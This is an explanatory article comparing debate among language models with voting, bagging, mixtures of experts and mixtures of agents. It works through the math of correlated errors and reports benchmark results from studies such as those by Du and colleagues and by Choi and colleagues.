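# Debate among language models compared with bagging and mixtures of experts

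## Three ways to combine language models

In a debate among language models, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again, for one or more rounds. This is one of three common ways to get a single answer from a group of models. In the simplest, which derives from bagging, the models work separately and the most common answer is chosen. Another, which derives from the mixture of experts, gives each model a weight that depends on the question, so that the model best suited to it counts most. Bagging and the mixture of experts date from the 1990s, while most research on debate among language models dates from 2023 or later. Supporters of debate hope that it will make answers more accurate and more truthful, and perhaps bring out ideas that no single model would have produced. Researchers disagree about how much the arguing itself contributes.

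An agent, in what follows, is one language model, or one separately prompted copy of a model, that takes part in a group.

### Why one model gives several answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one. If the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), the same question will get more or less the same answer every time. Usually it draws at random instead, picking more probable tokens more often. The temperature setting controls how likely it is to pick the less probable ones. Other settings exclude the least probable tokens altogether. Nucleus sampling, for instance, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. A single different token near the start can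 change the rest of the answer, so a model asked the same question five times may well give three different answers.

The variation matters most when the model writes out its working. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, defined a chain of thought as "a series of intermediate reasoning steps". Asked how many cars are in a car park that held three before two more arrived, a model prompted to reason this way writes that there were three cars, that two more came and that 3 + 2 = 5, and then gives the answer. Wei and colleagues put eight worked examples of this sort into the prompt of PaLM 540B, a large Google model of the time, and got the best score then on record on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. Debate also depends on written steps, because they give a second model something to check.

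One problem can illustrate all three methods. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems are in it? There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the answer is 595. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) used this question in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* to illustrate their debate procedure, which has become the standard one.

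### Voting and bagging

Suppose five agents work on the chest problem separately. Three answer 595, one answers 225 and one answers 560, so the vote returns 595. The agents don't communicate, and the vote counts only their answers, not their reasoning. Voting also doesn't protect against a shared mistake. If three of the five had misread "35 fewer" in the same way, their wrong total would have won. This danger is usually called error correlation, the degree to which models get the same questions wrong, or are wrong in the same way.

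The five agents do not have to be different models. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency, a vote over several answers sampled from one model, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 chains of thought per question and took the most common final answer. With PaLM 540B, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. They argue that many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while faulty ones are less likely to reach the same wrong answer. The method needs answers that a program can match and count, so there is no obvious way to take a majority among forty essays without a test of when two essays agree.

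Bagging, as described in Breiman's *Bagging Predictors* (1996), trains copies of a predictor on different random samples of one training set. Each sample is drawn with replacement and is the same size as the original set, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. Breiman used 50 copies in his tests with classification trees and 25 with regression trees. He averages their outputs if the answer is a number and takes a vote if it is a category. The gain depends on the copies differing from one another. Breiman found that bagging could slightly worsen a predictor that barely changes when the data change a little.

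Strict bagging is hardly practical with large language models. Training just one usually costs tens of millions of dollars and can take months, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). Instead, people sample several answers from one trained model, relying on the random choice of tokens to make them differ, or use several models that different companies have already trained. So when someone in this field compares debate with "bagging", they nearly always mean a vote among the answers.

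### Mixture of experts

A mixture of experts divides the work. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, presented it as a system of many separate networks, each of which learns to handle a subset of the training cases. In the version that Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, describe, a further network, the gating network, looks at the input and gives each expert a weight. The weights are never negative and always sum to one. With two experts the output is

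y = g₁y₁ + g₂y₂

where y₁ and y₂ are the experts' outputs and g₁ and g₂ their weights. Deciding on the weights for a given question is routing.

Jacobs and Jordan tried this on a simulated retina that showed one of nine objects in one of nine places. The system had to either name the object or locate it, and the gating network received only a signal indicating which task to do. Jacobs and Jordan didn't assign the tasks to particular experts, but in every run one of the larger experts ended up naming the objects, and the smallest, a single-layer network, ended up locating them, which was the easier task.

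Suppose the chest question goes to two experts, which answer 595 and 225, and the gating network gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The formula gives 558, which is useless. Averaging suits quantities for which a close answer is good enough, such as the movement of a robot arm. For a question with one exact answer, it would make more sense for a system of language models to send the whole question to the model with the highest weight, or to count votes by weight. Either way, the gating network passes only a weight to the step that combines the outputs, and the experts never see each other's work. If the gating network had favoured the wrong expert, the system would have returned 225, and no later step would have caught the error.

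### Debate

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) formally defines debate in a way that covers most systems in use. Each agent first answers alone. In every later round, it receives the question again with the previous round's responses from the agents it can see, and writes a new response. After the last round, the agents vote with their final answers. In some designs each agent reads all the others' responses, in others it reads only those of a few neighbours, and in others a central agent collects the responses and writes the update. Choi and colleagues point out that a debate with no later rounds is simply a vote, so evaluations of debate should measure what those rounds add.

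Du and colleagues, who ran most of their experiments on a ChatGPT model, give an example with two agents and three rounds. In the first round, Agent 2 calculates 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and gets a total of 595. Agent 1 writes x for the number of rubies, then subtracts the 35 again when it counts the emeralds. It is left with an unknown it cannot solve for, and settles by trial and error on x = 40 and a total of 225. Because the two agents disagree, a vote after this round would be a tie.

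Each agent then receives the other's full solution and is prompted to update its response. Agent 1 now calculates the rubies as 175 − 35 = 140, matching Agent 2, but it repeats part of its earlier mistake by subtracting 35 from the emeralds and gets a total of 560. Agent 2 stays at 595. In the third round, Agent 1 also gives 595.

The argument between the agents plainly helped in the second round, when Agent 1 redid a step and got it right. The third round is harder to interpret. In its last reply, Agent 1 agrees with the other solution and repeats the figures of 140 and 595, but without counting the emeralds again, which is where it had still been wrong. It may have corrected the mistake, or it may have adopted the other answer because Agent 2 stuck to it. The latter would be conformity, which means changing an answer because others hold a different one, and not because of their reasons.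 Here the change led to the correct answer, but the same reply would have looked just as cooperative if Agent 2 had been wrong.

### Similar names for different things

"Mixture of experts" now most often refers to a design within a single model. Large language models consist of many layers, and in some models certain layers contain several parallel sub-networks, or "experts". To save computation, a small router picks only one or two experts for each token, as van Duijn and colleagues describe. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on any one token. Each expert is only part of a model and could not answer the question about the chest on its own. A model built this way still counts as one agent in a vote or debate.

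A "mixture of agents" arranges complete language models in layers. The models in the first layer answer the question, each model in the next layer receives all of those answers as text and writes a new one, and a last model writes the final answer. No gating network assigns weights. Because the models pass on whole answers, this method is closer to debate than to the classical mixture of experts. Unlike in debate, the text moves only forward, so no agent has to reconsider its own answer in light of criticism.

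"Debate" also has two meanings. In the procedure of Du and colleagues, the agents seek agreement and may change their minds at any time, and the result is whatever answer they end up with. In a judged debate, two agents defend fixed opposing answers and a third party decides between them. One agent would have to argue for 225 even if it had worked out a different answer, and the outcome would depend on whether the judge noticed the extra 35. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a related design by Liang and others, in which two agents take opposite sides while a third acts as judge and steers the discussion to a solution. It was meant to counter a weakness of self-review, in which a model already confident in a wrong approach tends to grow more confident with each review. Results from one kind of debate do not necessarily apply to the other, because agents seeking agreement can converge on an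 error, while a judge can be persuaded by a better advocate with a weaker case.

### The dispute

In *EVINCE*, the Stanford researcher Edward Chang (2024) argues that most debate systems still follow the mixture-of-experts pattern. In his view they "rely on redundancy to mask errors", and their debates often become repetitive, reinforce flawed reasoning or end in inconsistent conclusions. He proposes a structured debate in which two models of about equal ability start in strong opposition. The system controls how strongly they disagree through a prompt setting called contentiousness, which it lowers as new points run out, until the models write a joint conclusion. Chang, who tested the idea with GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini, expects structured debate to improve accuracy and also to reveal problems that extra copies of the same answer would not, such as missing information about a patient or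 a wrong label in the data.

Chang uses "mixture of experts" loosely. Voting and bagging rely on redundancy, but the experts of Jacobs and Jordan are nearly the opposite of redundant, because training pushes each of them towards different cases. Chang's criticism makes better sense as a claim that ordinary debates benefit from the number of answers they collect but gain little from the content of the arguments.

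Some critics of debate would largely accept the charge in that form. Choi and colleagues, working mainly with small models (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B), conclude that voting alone accounts for most of the gains usually credited to debate. Du and colleagues had earlier found that debate outperformed a majority vote with three copies of ChatGPT. Chang proposes improving the debate, but Choi and colleagues think a plain vote is more reliable in many practical settings. They still report improvements when they change the debate procedure so that correct answers have more influence than wrong ones.

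The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a well-designed debate can do something that a vote using the same amount of computation cannot. The amount matters because debating agents write a new answer in every round and read everyone else's, and the same computation could produce more answers for a vote. A comparison can control for this by giving each method the same number of tokens or samples. The most informative questions are those on which the majority starts out wrong, since a vote at that point can only confirm the error. Du and colleagues describe cases in which every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still ended with the right one. These cases show that debate can correct errors that a vote over the opening answers cannot, but they settle little without a count of the debates in which agents were talked out of a right answer.

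## How bagging and mixtures of experts use differences between models

A group of models can outperform its members only if the members differ. Bagging averages the models' outputs or takes a vote, which cancels part of their errors when those errors differ. A mixture of experts uses the models' different strengths. The possible gain from applying either method to a group of language models depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

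### When bagging helps

Bagging trains each copy of a predictor on its own resample of the training data. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the original cases on average. The copies might be decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple tests.

On one simulated data set, Breiman found that a single tree misclassified 29.1% of the test cases, while a vote among 50 bagged trees misclassified 19.3%. Ten trees brought the error down to 21.8%, and 100 trees gave the same error as 50. Bagging helps trees because a small change in the training data can produce a very different tree. It did not help a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training case, on any of the six data sets Breiman tried. The most similar case appears in about 63% of the resamples, so its label nearly always wins the vote.

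### What averaging can and cannot cancel

Suppose that N members are equally good, that the prediction of each one varies by chance with variance σ², and that any two predictions have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average contains N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by N². This simplifies to

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman give this formula in *Random Forests*, a chapter of their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. Extra members shrink only the second term. With σ² = 1, the variance of the average is:

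| Correlation ρ | 5 members | 50 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.216 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.608 | 0.60 |

With a correlation of 0.6 between members, averaging five of them removes about a third of the variance, and adding another 45 removes little more. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) expresses this as an effective group size, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of members and ρ is their correlation. At this correlation, five members are equivalent to about one and a half independent ones.

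A random forest is a version of bagging designed to lower ρ. Each split considers only a few randomly selected variables, so different trees rely on different information. On a spam-filtering data set, the forest in *Random Forests* misclassified 4.88% of messages, compared with 5.4% for plain bagging. Neither method reduces bias, the part of the error that stays the same from one resample to the next, so if all the trees tend to predict too high, their average does too.

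Krogh and Vedelsby found a second way of looking at averages, which applies to any single question and needs no assumptions about chance. In *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, they showed that, for squared errors,

error of the average = average error of the members − spread of the members

where the spread, which they call the ambiguity, is the average squared distance of the members from their own average. Suppose the true answer is 10 and two models guess 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The guesses average 11, and each lies 3 away from that, so the spread is 9. The average guess should therefore have an error of 10 − 9 = 1, and it does, since 11 misses the truth by 1.

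If the guesses are instead 12 and 14, the members' errors are still 4 and 16, but both guesses are too high and the spread is only 1. Their average of 13 has an error of 9. This is lower than the members' average error of 10, as it always is unless the members are identical, but higher than the error of 4 for the guess of 12 alone. Averaging protects against picking a bad member but doesn't guarantee a result as good as the best member's.

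Increasing disagreement often makes the individual models less accurate, which can offset the benefit shown in the formula. Krogh and Vedelsby tried to make five small neural networks disagree more by withholding a different 40 of the 200 training examples from each. The group's error was no lower than when every network saw all 200. In other set-ups, withholding examples sometimes raised the error and sometimes lowered it. Each network had less to learn from, and the extra disagreement did not reliably make up for that.

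### From averages to votes

Voting suits questions with one exact answer. If five independent voters are each right 60% of the time on a question with two possible answers, the majority is right 68.3% of the time (exactly three are right 34.6% of the time, four 25.9% and all five 7.8%). If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 31.7% of the time. Breiman noted that voting can make a poor classifier worse, whereas averaging numbers cannot make the typical member's error worse. The 50% accuracy threshold for voting to help applies only when there are two possible answers. In an arithmetic problem, a right answer with 40% of the votes can still win if the other votes are scattered among different wrong answers.

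Correlation limits votes much as it limits averages. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the voting version of the variance formula. If N voters are each right with probability p, and the correlation between any two voters being right is ρ, the share of correct votes has variance p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. As N grows, this approaches p(1 − p)ρ instead of zero, so most voters will be wrong on some questions however large the group is.

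*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates how correlated errors limit the accuracy of a majority vote. In its mathematical model, a shared hidden factor raises or lowers every member's chance of error on a given question. If voters are independent and each is right 60% of the time, the majority vote of a large enough group is almost always right. If the hidden scores behind their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the paper's formula limits the group's accuracy to about 63% however many voters it has, which is less than five independent voters would achieve.

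### Votes over one model's samples

Self-consistency, which samples several answers from one model and takes a vote, closely resembles bagging. Both run one procedure many times with random variation and then count the results, and Wang and colleagues described their method as a kind of "self-ensemble". But while bagging varies the training data, self-consistency varies only the choice of tokens, so every sample comes from the same model, with the same gaps in its knowledge and the same tendency to misread certain phrases.

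As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of a vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right, according to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*. Suppose a model solving the chest problem from the previous section misreads "35 fewer" in the same way in 60% of its samples and gets the right total in the other 40%. A vote over five samples then returns the wrong total 68.3% of the time, and a vote over 500 almost always does.

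In the original experiments, Wang and colleagues asked UL2-20B, a fairly small model, to join the last letters of four words. It scored zero both with a single answer and with a vote over 40 answers. On grade-school maths problems, a version of GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) already found the right answer fairly often, and the same vote raised its score from 60.1% to 78.0%.

A more elaborate vote can be slightly more accurate than a plain majority. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, drew 128 samples from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, for each of 12,032 questions in the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. They divided the samples into 16 groups of eight. If the samples in a group disagreed, part of its vote went to groups with similar written reasoning. This method scored 42.2%, against 40.7% for a plain majority of the groups. At least one group chose the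 right answer on only 44.7% of the questions, so no method of choosing among the groups' answers could have scored higher than that.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

An obvious remedy is to poll models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) checked how different such models are in practice. They took the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

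When both models in a pair answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have given 33%. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Sharing a developer raised agreement on Hugging Face by about seven points, and so did sharing a base architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, so choosing the most accurate models for a group makes shared errors more likely.

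Random choice is a weak baseline for these figures, because a well-written question contains a tempting wrong option that would mislead independent solvers too. Some of the questions are also faulty. Both leaderboards draw on the MMLU family of tests, and the original MMLU has enough wrong answer keys that other researchers published a corrected subset, MMLU-Redux. Two good models that both answer a mislabelled question correctly would count as sharing an error, which may explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors.

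Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task without fixed options. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings to get each model's errors. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65, close to the 0.6 in the example above. The true correlation could be lower, because every model is compared with the same human rating, and any quirk in that rating looks like an error the models share.

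Later studies tested voting directly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper presents this as a sign that the group collectively knew the answers, which seems too generous, because on a test with four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

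*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined panels of language models that evaluate other models' output. Nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and the panel did not meaningfully beat its best member. Reweighting the judges could not make up for their lack of independence.

This is consistent with the large gains from self-consistency because the comparisons differ. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) notes that self-consistency studies mostly compare a vote over one model's samples with a single answer from that model. A mixed group of models is worth using only if its vote beats its strongest member, which is a harder test.

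### How a gate learns to route

A mixture of experts tries to avoid errors instead of cancelling them. In the system of Jacobs and colleagues, the experts and the gating network learn together, and the gate starts out giving every expert the same weight. For each input it computes a score xᵢ for each expert and turns the scores into weights:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The choice of which error to minimise in training is important. Earlier systems minimised the error of the blended output. With the earlier guesses of 8 and 14, equal weights and a true answer of 10, the blend is 11. Its error is only 1, so training does little to improve either expert. Jacobs and colleagues found that this target leads experts to compensate for one another's errors, so the system uses many of them on every case.

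They instead treated the weights as the probabilities of picking each expert and minimised the expected error of the one picked. In the example, that error is half of 4 plus half of 16, which is 10. The weighted average of the guesses has an error of only 1, and the difference of 9 is the spread in Krogh and Vedelsby's formula. Errors that cancel therefore don't reduce the expected error, and each expert has to get close to the truth alone. An expert gains weight on similar inputs if its error is below the weighted average error and loses weight if it is above. In the example, the expert that guessed 8 would gain weight. Their simulations used a logarithmic variant, which speeds up learning for the best-fitting expert early on.

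The test used recordings of four vowels by 75 speakers, 50 for training and 25 for testing. Each expert could separate vowels only by a straight line. Some experts learned to separate one pair of easily confused vowels, and others learned the second pair. Mixtures of four and eight experts both got 90% of the test cases right, the same as ordinary networks with about as many parameters, but needed only about half as many passes through the training data. In every run, all but two or three experts ended up with weights near zero.

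Whether routing beats averaging depends on how the members' errors relate to one another. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) regard debate as a form of untrained routing. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, they extend Krogh and Vedelsby's formula to weights that change with the question. Routing beats averaging when relying on better members reduces error by more than the loss of spread among the members' answers increases it.

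If the true value is 10 and two equally weighted members guess 8 and 14, giving all the weight to the better guess lowers the members' weighted squared error from 10 to 4. But it also removes a spread of 9, so the squared error of the combined guess rises from 1 to 4. With guesses of 12 and 14, the same change removes a spread of only 1, and the combined error falls from 9 to 4. Routing is therefore most attractive when members err in the same direction, as language models often seem to, provided that something can identify the better member. Jacobs and colleagues had labelled examples from which the gate could learn to do this, whereas a few language models bought from different companies come with no gate.

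### Mixtures of agents

A mixture of agents replaces the gate with another language model. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang et al., 2024) calls the models that write the first answers proposers and the model that combines those answers the aggregator. The aggregator receives the proposed answers with a warning that some may be biased or wrong and an instruction to write a single better one. The method needs no training because the aggregator weighs the answers as it reads them.

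The main version had three layers of six openly available models, with Qwen1.5-110B-Chat as the last aggregator. It was tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an evaluator based on GPT-4 compares a system's answers to 805 everyday instructions with GPT-4's answers and estimates which ones people would prefer. After a correction for answer length, the mixture won 65.1% of these comparisons, and GPT-4o, then a leading model, won 57.5%. An aggregator that wrote a new answer also did clearly better than one that picked the best proposal. The method has done well on questions with definite answers too. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) found that it outperformed self-consistency with equal compute when Llama 3.1 70B filled every role.

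Wang and colleagues credited part of their result to using different models. In a two-layer version, six different proposers scored 61.3%, while six samples from one model scored 56.7%. That model seems to have been Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, which also scored 56.7% in a separate comparison of proposers. In that comparison, WizardLM 8x22B scored 63.8% as the only proposer, more than the mix of six.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, based their case against mixing on the same effect. They kept the aggregator and replaced the six proposers with six samples from the strongest of them, WizardLM-2-8x22B. This scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for the mix. On its own, WizardLM scored 53% and the other five models scored between 25% and 44%, so mixing replaced good drafts with considerably worse ones.

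They then ran smaller models on three tests with definite answers: MMLU-Redux for general knowledge, CRUX for predicting what short programs do, and MATH for competition problems. Across some 70 groups of proposers on each test, results were better when the proposers were more accurate and when their answers were more varied, but accuracy mattered more. On CRUX, an increase of one standard deviation in the proposers' average accuracy was associated with a gain of about 4.5 points, compared with 1.4 points for the same increase in variety.

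Li and colleagues also pooled the three tests without telling the system which one a question came from. A different model was best at each test. The two best mixes of models beat repeated samples from the best all-round model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, by 0.17 and 0.35 points, and the better mix scored 60.0%. Sampling only from the best model for each test, with the same aggregator, scored 62.7%, a much larger gain. That amounts to a mixture of experts with a gate that always picks the best model for the subject.

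The evidence is mainly against adding weak models. Li and colleagues combined 30 samples from Qwen2-7B on MMLU-Redux. Adding Llama-3.1-8B, which is about equally good at that test, raised the score by about two points, while adding DeepSeek-Coder, which is about five points worse, lowered it by more than 1.5 points. Following their advice also requires knowing beforehand which model is strongest on the questions at hand.

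### Reasons that nobody reads

In bagging, voting over samples and classical mixtures of experts, no member receives another's reasoning. Breiman considered this convenient because separate computers can train the copies without communicating, but it is a disadvantage when the minority is right. Suppose three of five agents subtract the 35 twice in the chest problem and two don't. The two correct solutions include the step that would expose the mistake, yet the vote still goes three to two against them. The method of Sakai and colleagues does use the written reasoning, but it measures only how similar the texts are, not whether a step is valid. The later layers of a mixture of agents are an exception, because the models there read whole answers and could detect that 35 was subtracted twice.

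Even when a program can count the answers, the count can hide a disagreement. For example, two medical reports may recommend the same drug for incompatible reasons, but a count of recommendations would show them as agreeing.

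## What an exchange of arguments adds to a vote

Debate shows each agent the others' reasoning before the final vote, so two agents with a correct solution can persuade three with a faulty one, or be persuaded by them. How often each happens depends on how agents revise their answers after reading, which researchers have modelled in two main ways. Choi and colleagues treat revision as counting, where every answer an agent reads adds to its belief in that answer. Bause and colleagues treat it as averaging, where some agents can carry more weight than others. Both models describe the kind of debate that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023.

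### The original experiments

In Du and colleagues' procedure, shown earlier with the chest problem, all agents revise at the same time, so none sees a new answer until the next round. With five or more agents, the replies became too long to copy in full into each prompt, so ChatGPT summarised them first.

Du and colleagues ran their main tests with three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early ChatGPT model, and two rounds of debate. They compared debate with a single agent and with a single agent that reviewed its own answer. On three of the six tests, they also compared it with a majority vote. The figure for chess move quality is a score from the engine Stockfish, and the other figures are percentages.

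| Test | One agent | Self-review | Vote of three | Debate of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Chess, quality of move | 91.4 | 102.1 | 102.2 | 122.9 |
| Chess, legality of move | 29.3 | 38.8 | – | 45.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.9 | 57.7 | – | 71.1 |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |

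Debate scored highest on all six tasks. Accuracy on arithmetic rose with more agents, and with more rounds up to about four. Giving the agents different personas, such as a doctor and a mathematician, raised the MMLU score from 71.1% to 74.2%. In a small trial on 20 maths problems, ChatGPT alone solved 14, Google's Bard alone solved 11, and the two solved 17 when they debated.

These results made debate popular, but they are weaker evidence about how debate compares with voting than the table suggests. The arithmetic and grade-school tests had only 100 questions each. Debate beat the vote by four points on grade-school maths, and each score had a margin of error nearly that large. Du and colleagues left the vote out of the last three tests because the answers were hard to compare. Biographies are hard to compare, but MMLU is multiple choice, so a program could easily have counted the answers.

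The scores also depend on how a program extracts the answers. Choi and colleagues ran the grade-school test with Qwen2.5-7B and extracted the answers by Du and colleagues' method. Debate scored 75.3% and a vote 67.0%. They then told every agent to end its reply with the answer in a fixed format, which made the program much less likely to miss a correct answer. Debate now scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. This makes a four-point lead weak evidence that debate beats a vote, though it doesn't prove that the original lead came from misread answers, because the original experiments used a different model.

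### Beliefs as counts

Choi and colleagues represent an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities. The agent draws a set of probabilities from this distribution and then uses them to draw its answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one therefore gives the right answer with probability 3/5.

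After each round, the agent updates its counts with the answers it has read, including its own last one:

new count for an answer = old count + number of agents that gave it

Suppose that five identical agents start with counts of 3 to 2 and that everyone reads everyone. Each is right 60% of the time, so on average three of the five answers are right and two are wrong. The expected counts are then 6 and 4, and the expected belief in the right answer is 6/10, exactly what it was before. The outcome of a particular exchange can be much better or worse than that:

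| Right answers among the five | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 80% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 70% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 60% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 40% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 30% |

The same thing happens with any starting counts. If an agent has a total count of n and a belief of p, and it reads m answers that are each right with probability p, its expected new belief is (np + mp)/(n + m), which equals p. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Choi and colleagues' main theorem is that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale as long as that belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition.

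Luck in the early rounds has a lasting effect. If four of the first five answers happen to be right, every agent moves to 70%, and the expected belief stays at 70% from then on. Later rounds change beliefs less, because the five new answers are half of the total count after the first exchange but only a third after the second.

The problem remains when agents differ in ability but count every answer equally. For example, if one expert has counts of 9 to 1 and four novices each have counts of 3 to 7, their average belief in the right answer is 42%. In an exchange, each agent reads 2.1 right answers on average, which moves the expert from 90% down to 74% and each novice from 30% up to 34%. The average is still 42%, because the expert loses as much as the four novices gain together. Choi and colleagues prove this more generally for groups in which every agent reads every answer and all have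 the same total count.

### What happens to the vote

The theorem is about the average agent, but a vote also depends on how independent the agents are. Before any exchange, five agents at 60% produce a correct majority 68.3% of the time, as in the earlier example. After one exchange, all five hold the same new belief, which may be anything from 30% to 80%. Weighting the vote's accuracy at each level by the probabilities in the table gives 66.7%. The agents' average accuracy is unchanged, but the vote is less accurate because an unlucky first round now lowers the accuracy of all five agents together.

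*PACE* (2026) takes this further with a simpler model, in which each agent either keeps its answer or copies that of another agent chosen at random. Copying doesn't change the agents' average accuracy, but eventually they all agree, and their shared answer is right exactly as often as a single agent's would have been. If five agents are each right 60% of the time, the accuracy of their majority vote therefore falls from 68.3% to 60%. Copying is harmless or even useful where voting does badly. If each agent is right only 40% of the time and there are two possible answers, the vote starts at 31.7% and copying raises it to 40%.

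Real debates can come close to this limit. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) measured how independent three agents remained over twelve rounds, using three different models. By the end, three debaters were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters. Agents that revised their answers the same number of times without reading anyone else's were still worth 1.70 to 2.10.

Choi and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how often a vote succeeds when the right answer is every agent's most likely one, but it is of little use for small groups. If there are four options and the right answer leads the next most likely by ten percentage points, the limit applies only to groups of more than 400 agents.

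### Seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues tested voting and debate on seven sets of 100 to 300 questions, using five agents that were all copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama3.1-8B. Depending on the debate, the agents read all the others' replies, some of them, or a central agent's update. Each debate had two, three or five exchanges.

Voting without debate had the highest average score for both models. With Qwen it averaged 76.9%, compared with 73.8% for the best of the nine kinds of debate. With Llama the averages were 72.4% and 69.9%. The arrangement with a central agent did worst, averaging less than a single agent working alone. The table gives Qwen's results for the best debate, in which all the agents read one another in two exchanges. The third column is the average accuracy of the individual agents after they had read one another once.

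| Test (Qwen2.5-7B) | One agent | Average agent after one exchange | Vote, no debate | Vote after two exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 54.0% | 99.0% | 76.0% |
| Grade-school maths | 87.1% | 77.4% | 94.0% | 88.7% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 80.2% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 49.4% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| Choosing how a text continues | 78.8% | 79.0% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
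| Common sense | 81.5% | 82.3% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| Choosing the better AI reply | 47.7% | 46.1% | 48.7% | 49.7% |

With Qwen, voting leads only because of the two maths tests. On the other five, debate averaged 70.3% and voting 69.1%. With Llama, voting was about 1.4 points ahead on the same five tests. One would expect small differences in either direction if debate neither helps nor harms much.

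The martingale theorem fits most of these results well. On the medical questions, for example, the average accuracy of Qwen's agents stayed between 80.2% and 80.3% through five exchanges. The theorem can't explain the results in arithmetic, where Qwen's agents averaged 81.4% alone and 54.0% after reading one another's answers once. Even the vote at the end of that debate was less accurate than a single agent. Choi and colleagues describe the averages as essentially flat, but their series starts after the first exchange, so it omits this drop. Accuracy in formal logic also fell during the debate, from 49.4% after the first exchange to 40.5% after the fifth.

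Agents that only counted answers would not get worse on average, so something else must have caused the decline. Choi and colleagues don't identify the cause. A small model may make more mistakes when it has to work through four other solutions, and a limit of 512 tokens per reply left little room for a fresh calculation. Du and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT sometimes failed to process all of a long debate and focused on the latest replies.

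Debate did not do the same damage to stronger models. With three copies of GPT-4, voting scored 99.7% on arithmetic and debate scored between 98.3% and 98.7%. On common sense, debate was ahead by less than one point. With Qwen2.5-32B, voting solved 94.3% of the grade-school problems and the best debate solved 94.0%. These results support the narrower claim that debate adds little to a vote on questions like these, not the claim that it usually makes agents much worse.

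### Debates that favour certain answers

If ordinary debate does not tend to move agents towards the right answer, the obvious remedy is to add a mechanism that does. Choi and colleagues first did this with an answer key, locking in each agent's answer as soon as it was right while agents with wrong answers went on revising. On formal logic questions, this raised Qwen's accuracy after five exchanges from 50.0% to 68.3%.

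Nobody has an answer key in practice, and Choi and colleagues present the result as an upper limit. A high score under this rule also doesn't show that the agents learned from the debate, because part of the gain must come from luck. An agent that picked one of four options at random in each round would have an 82% chance of picking the right one at least once in six tries, and the lock would then keep that answer.

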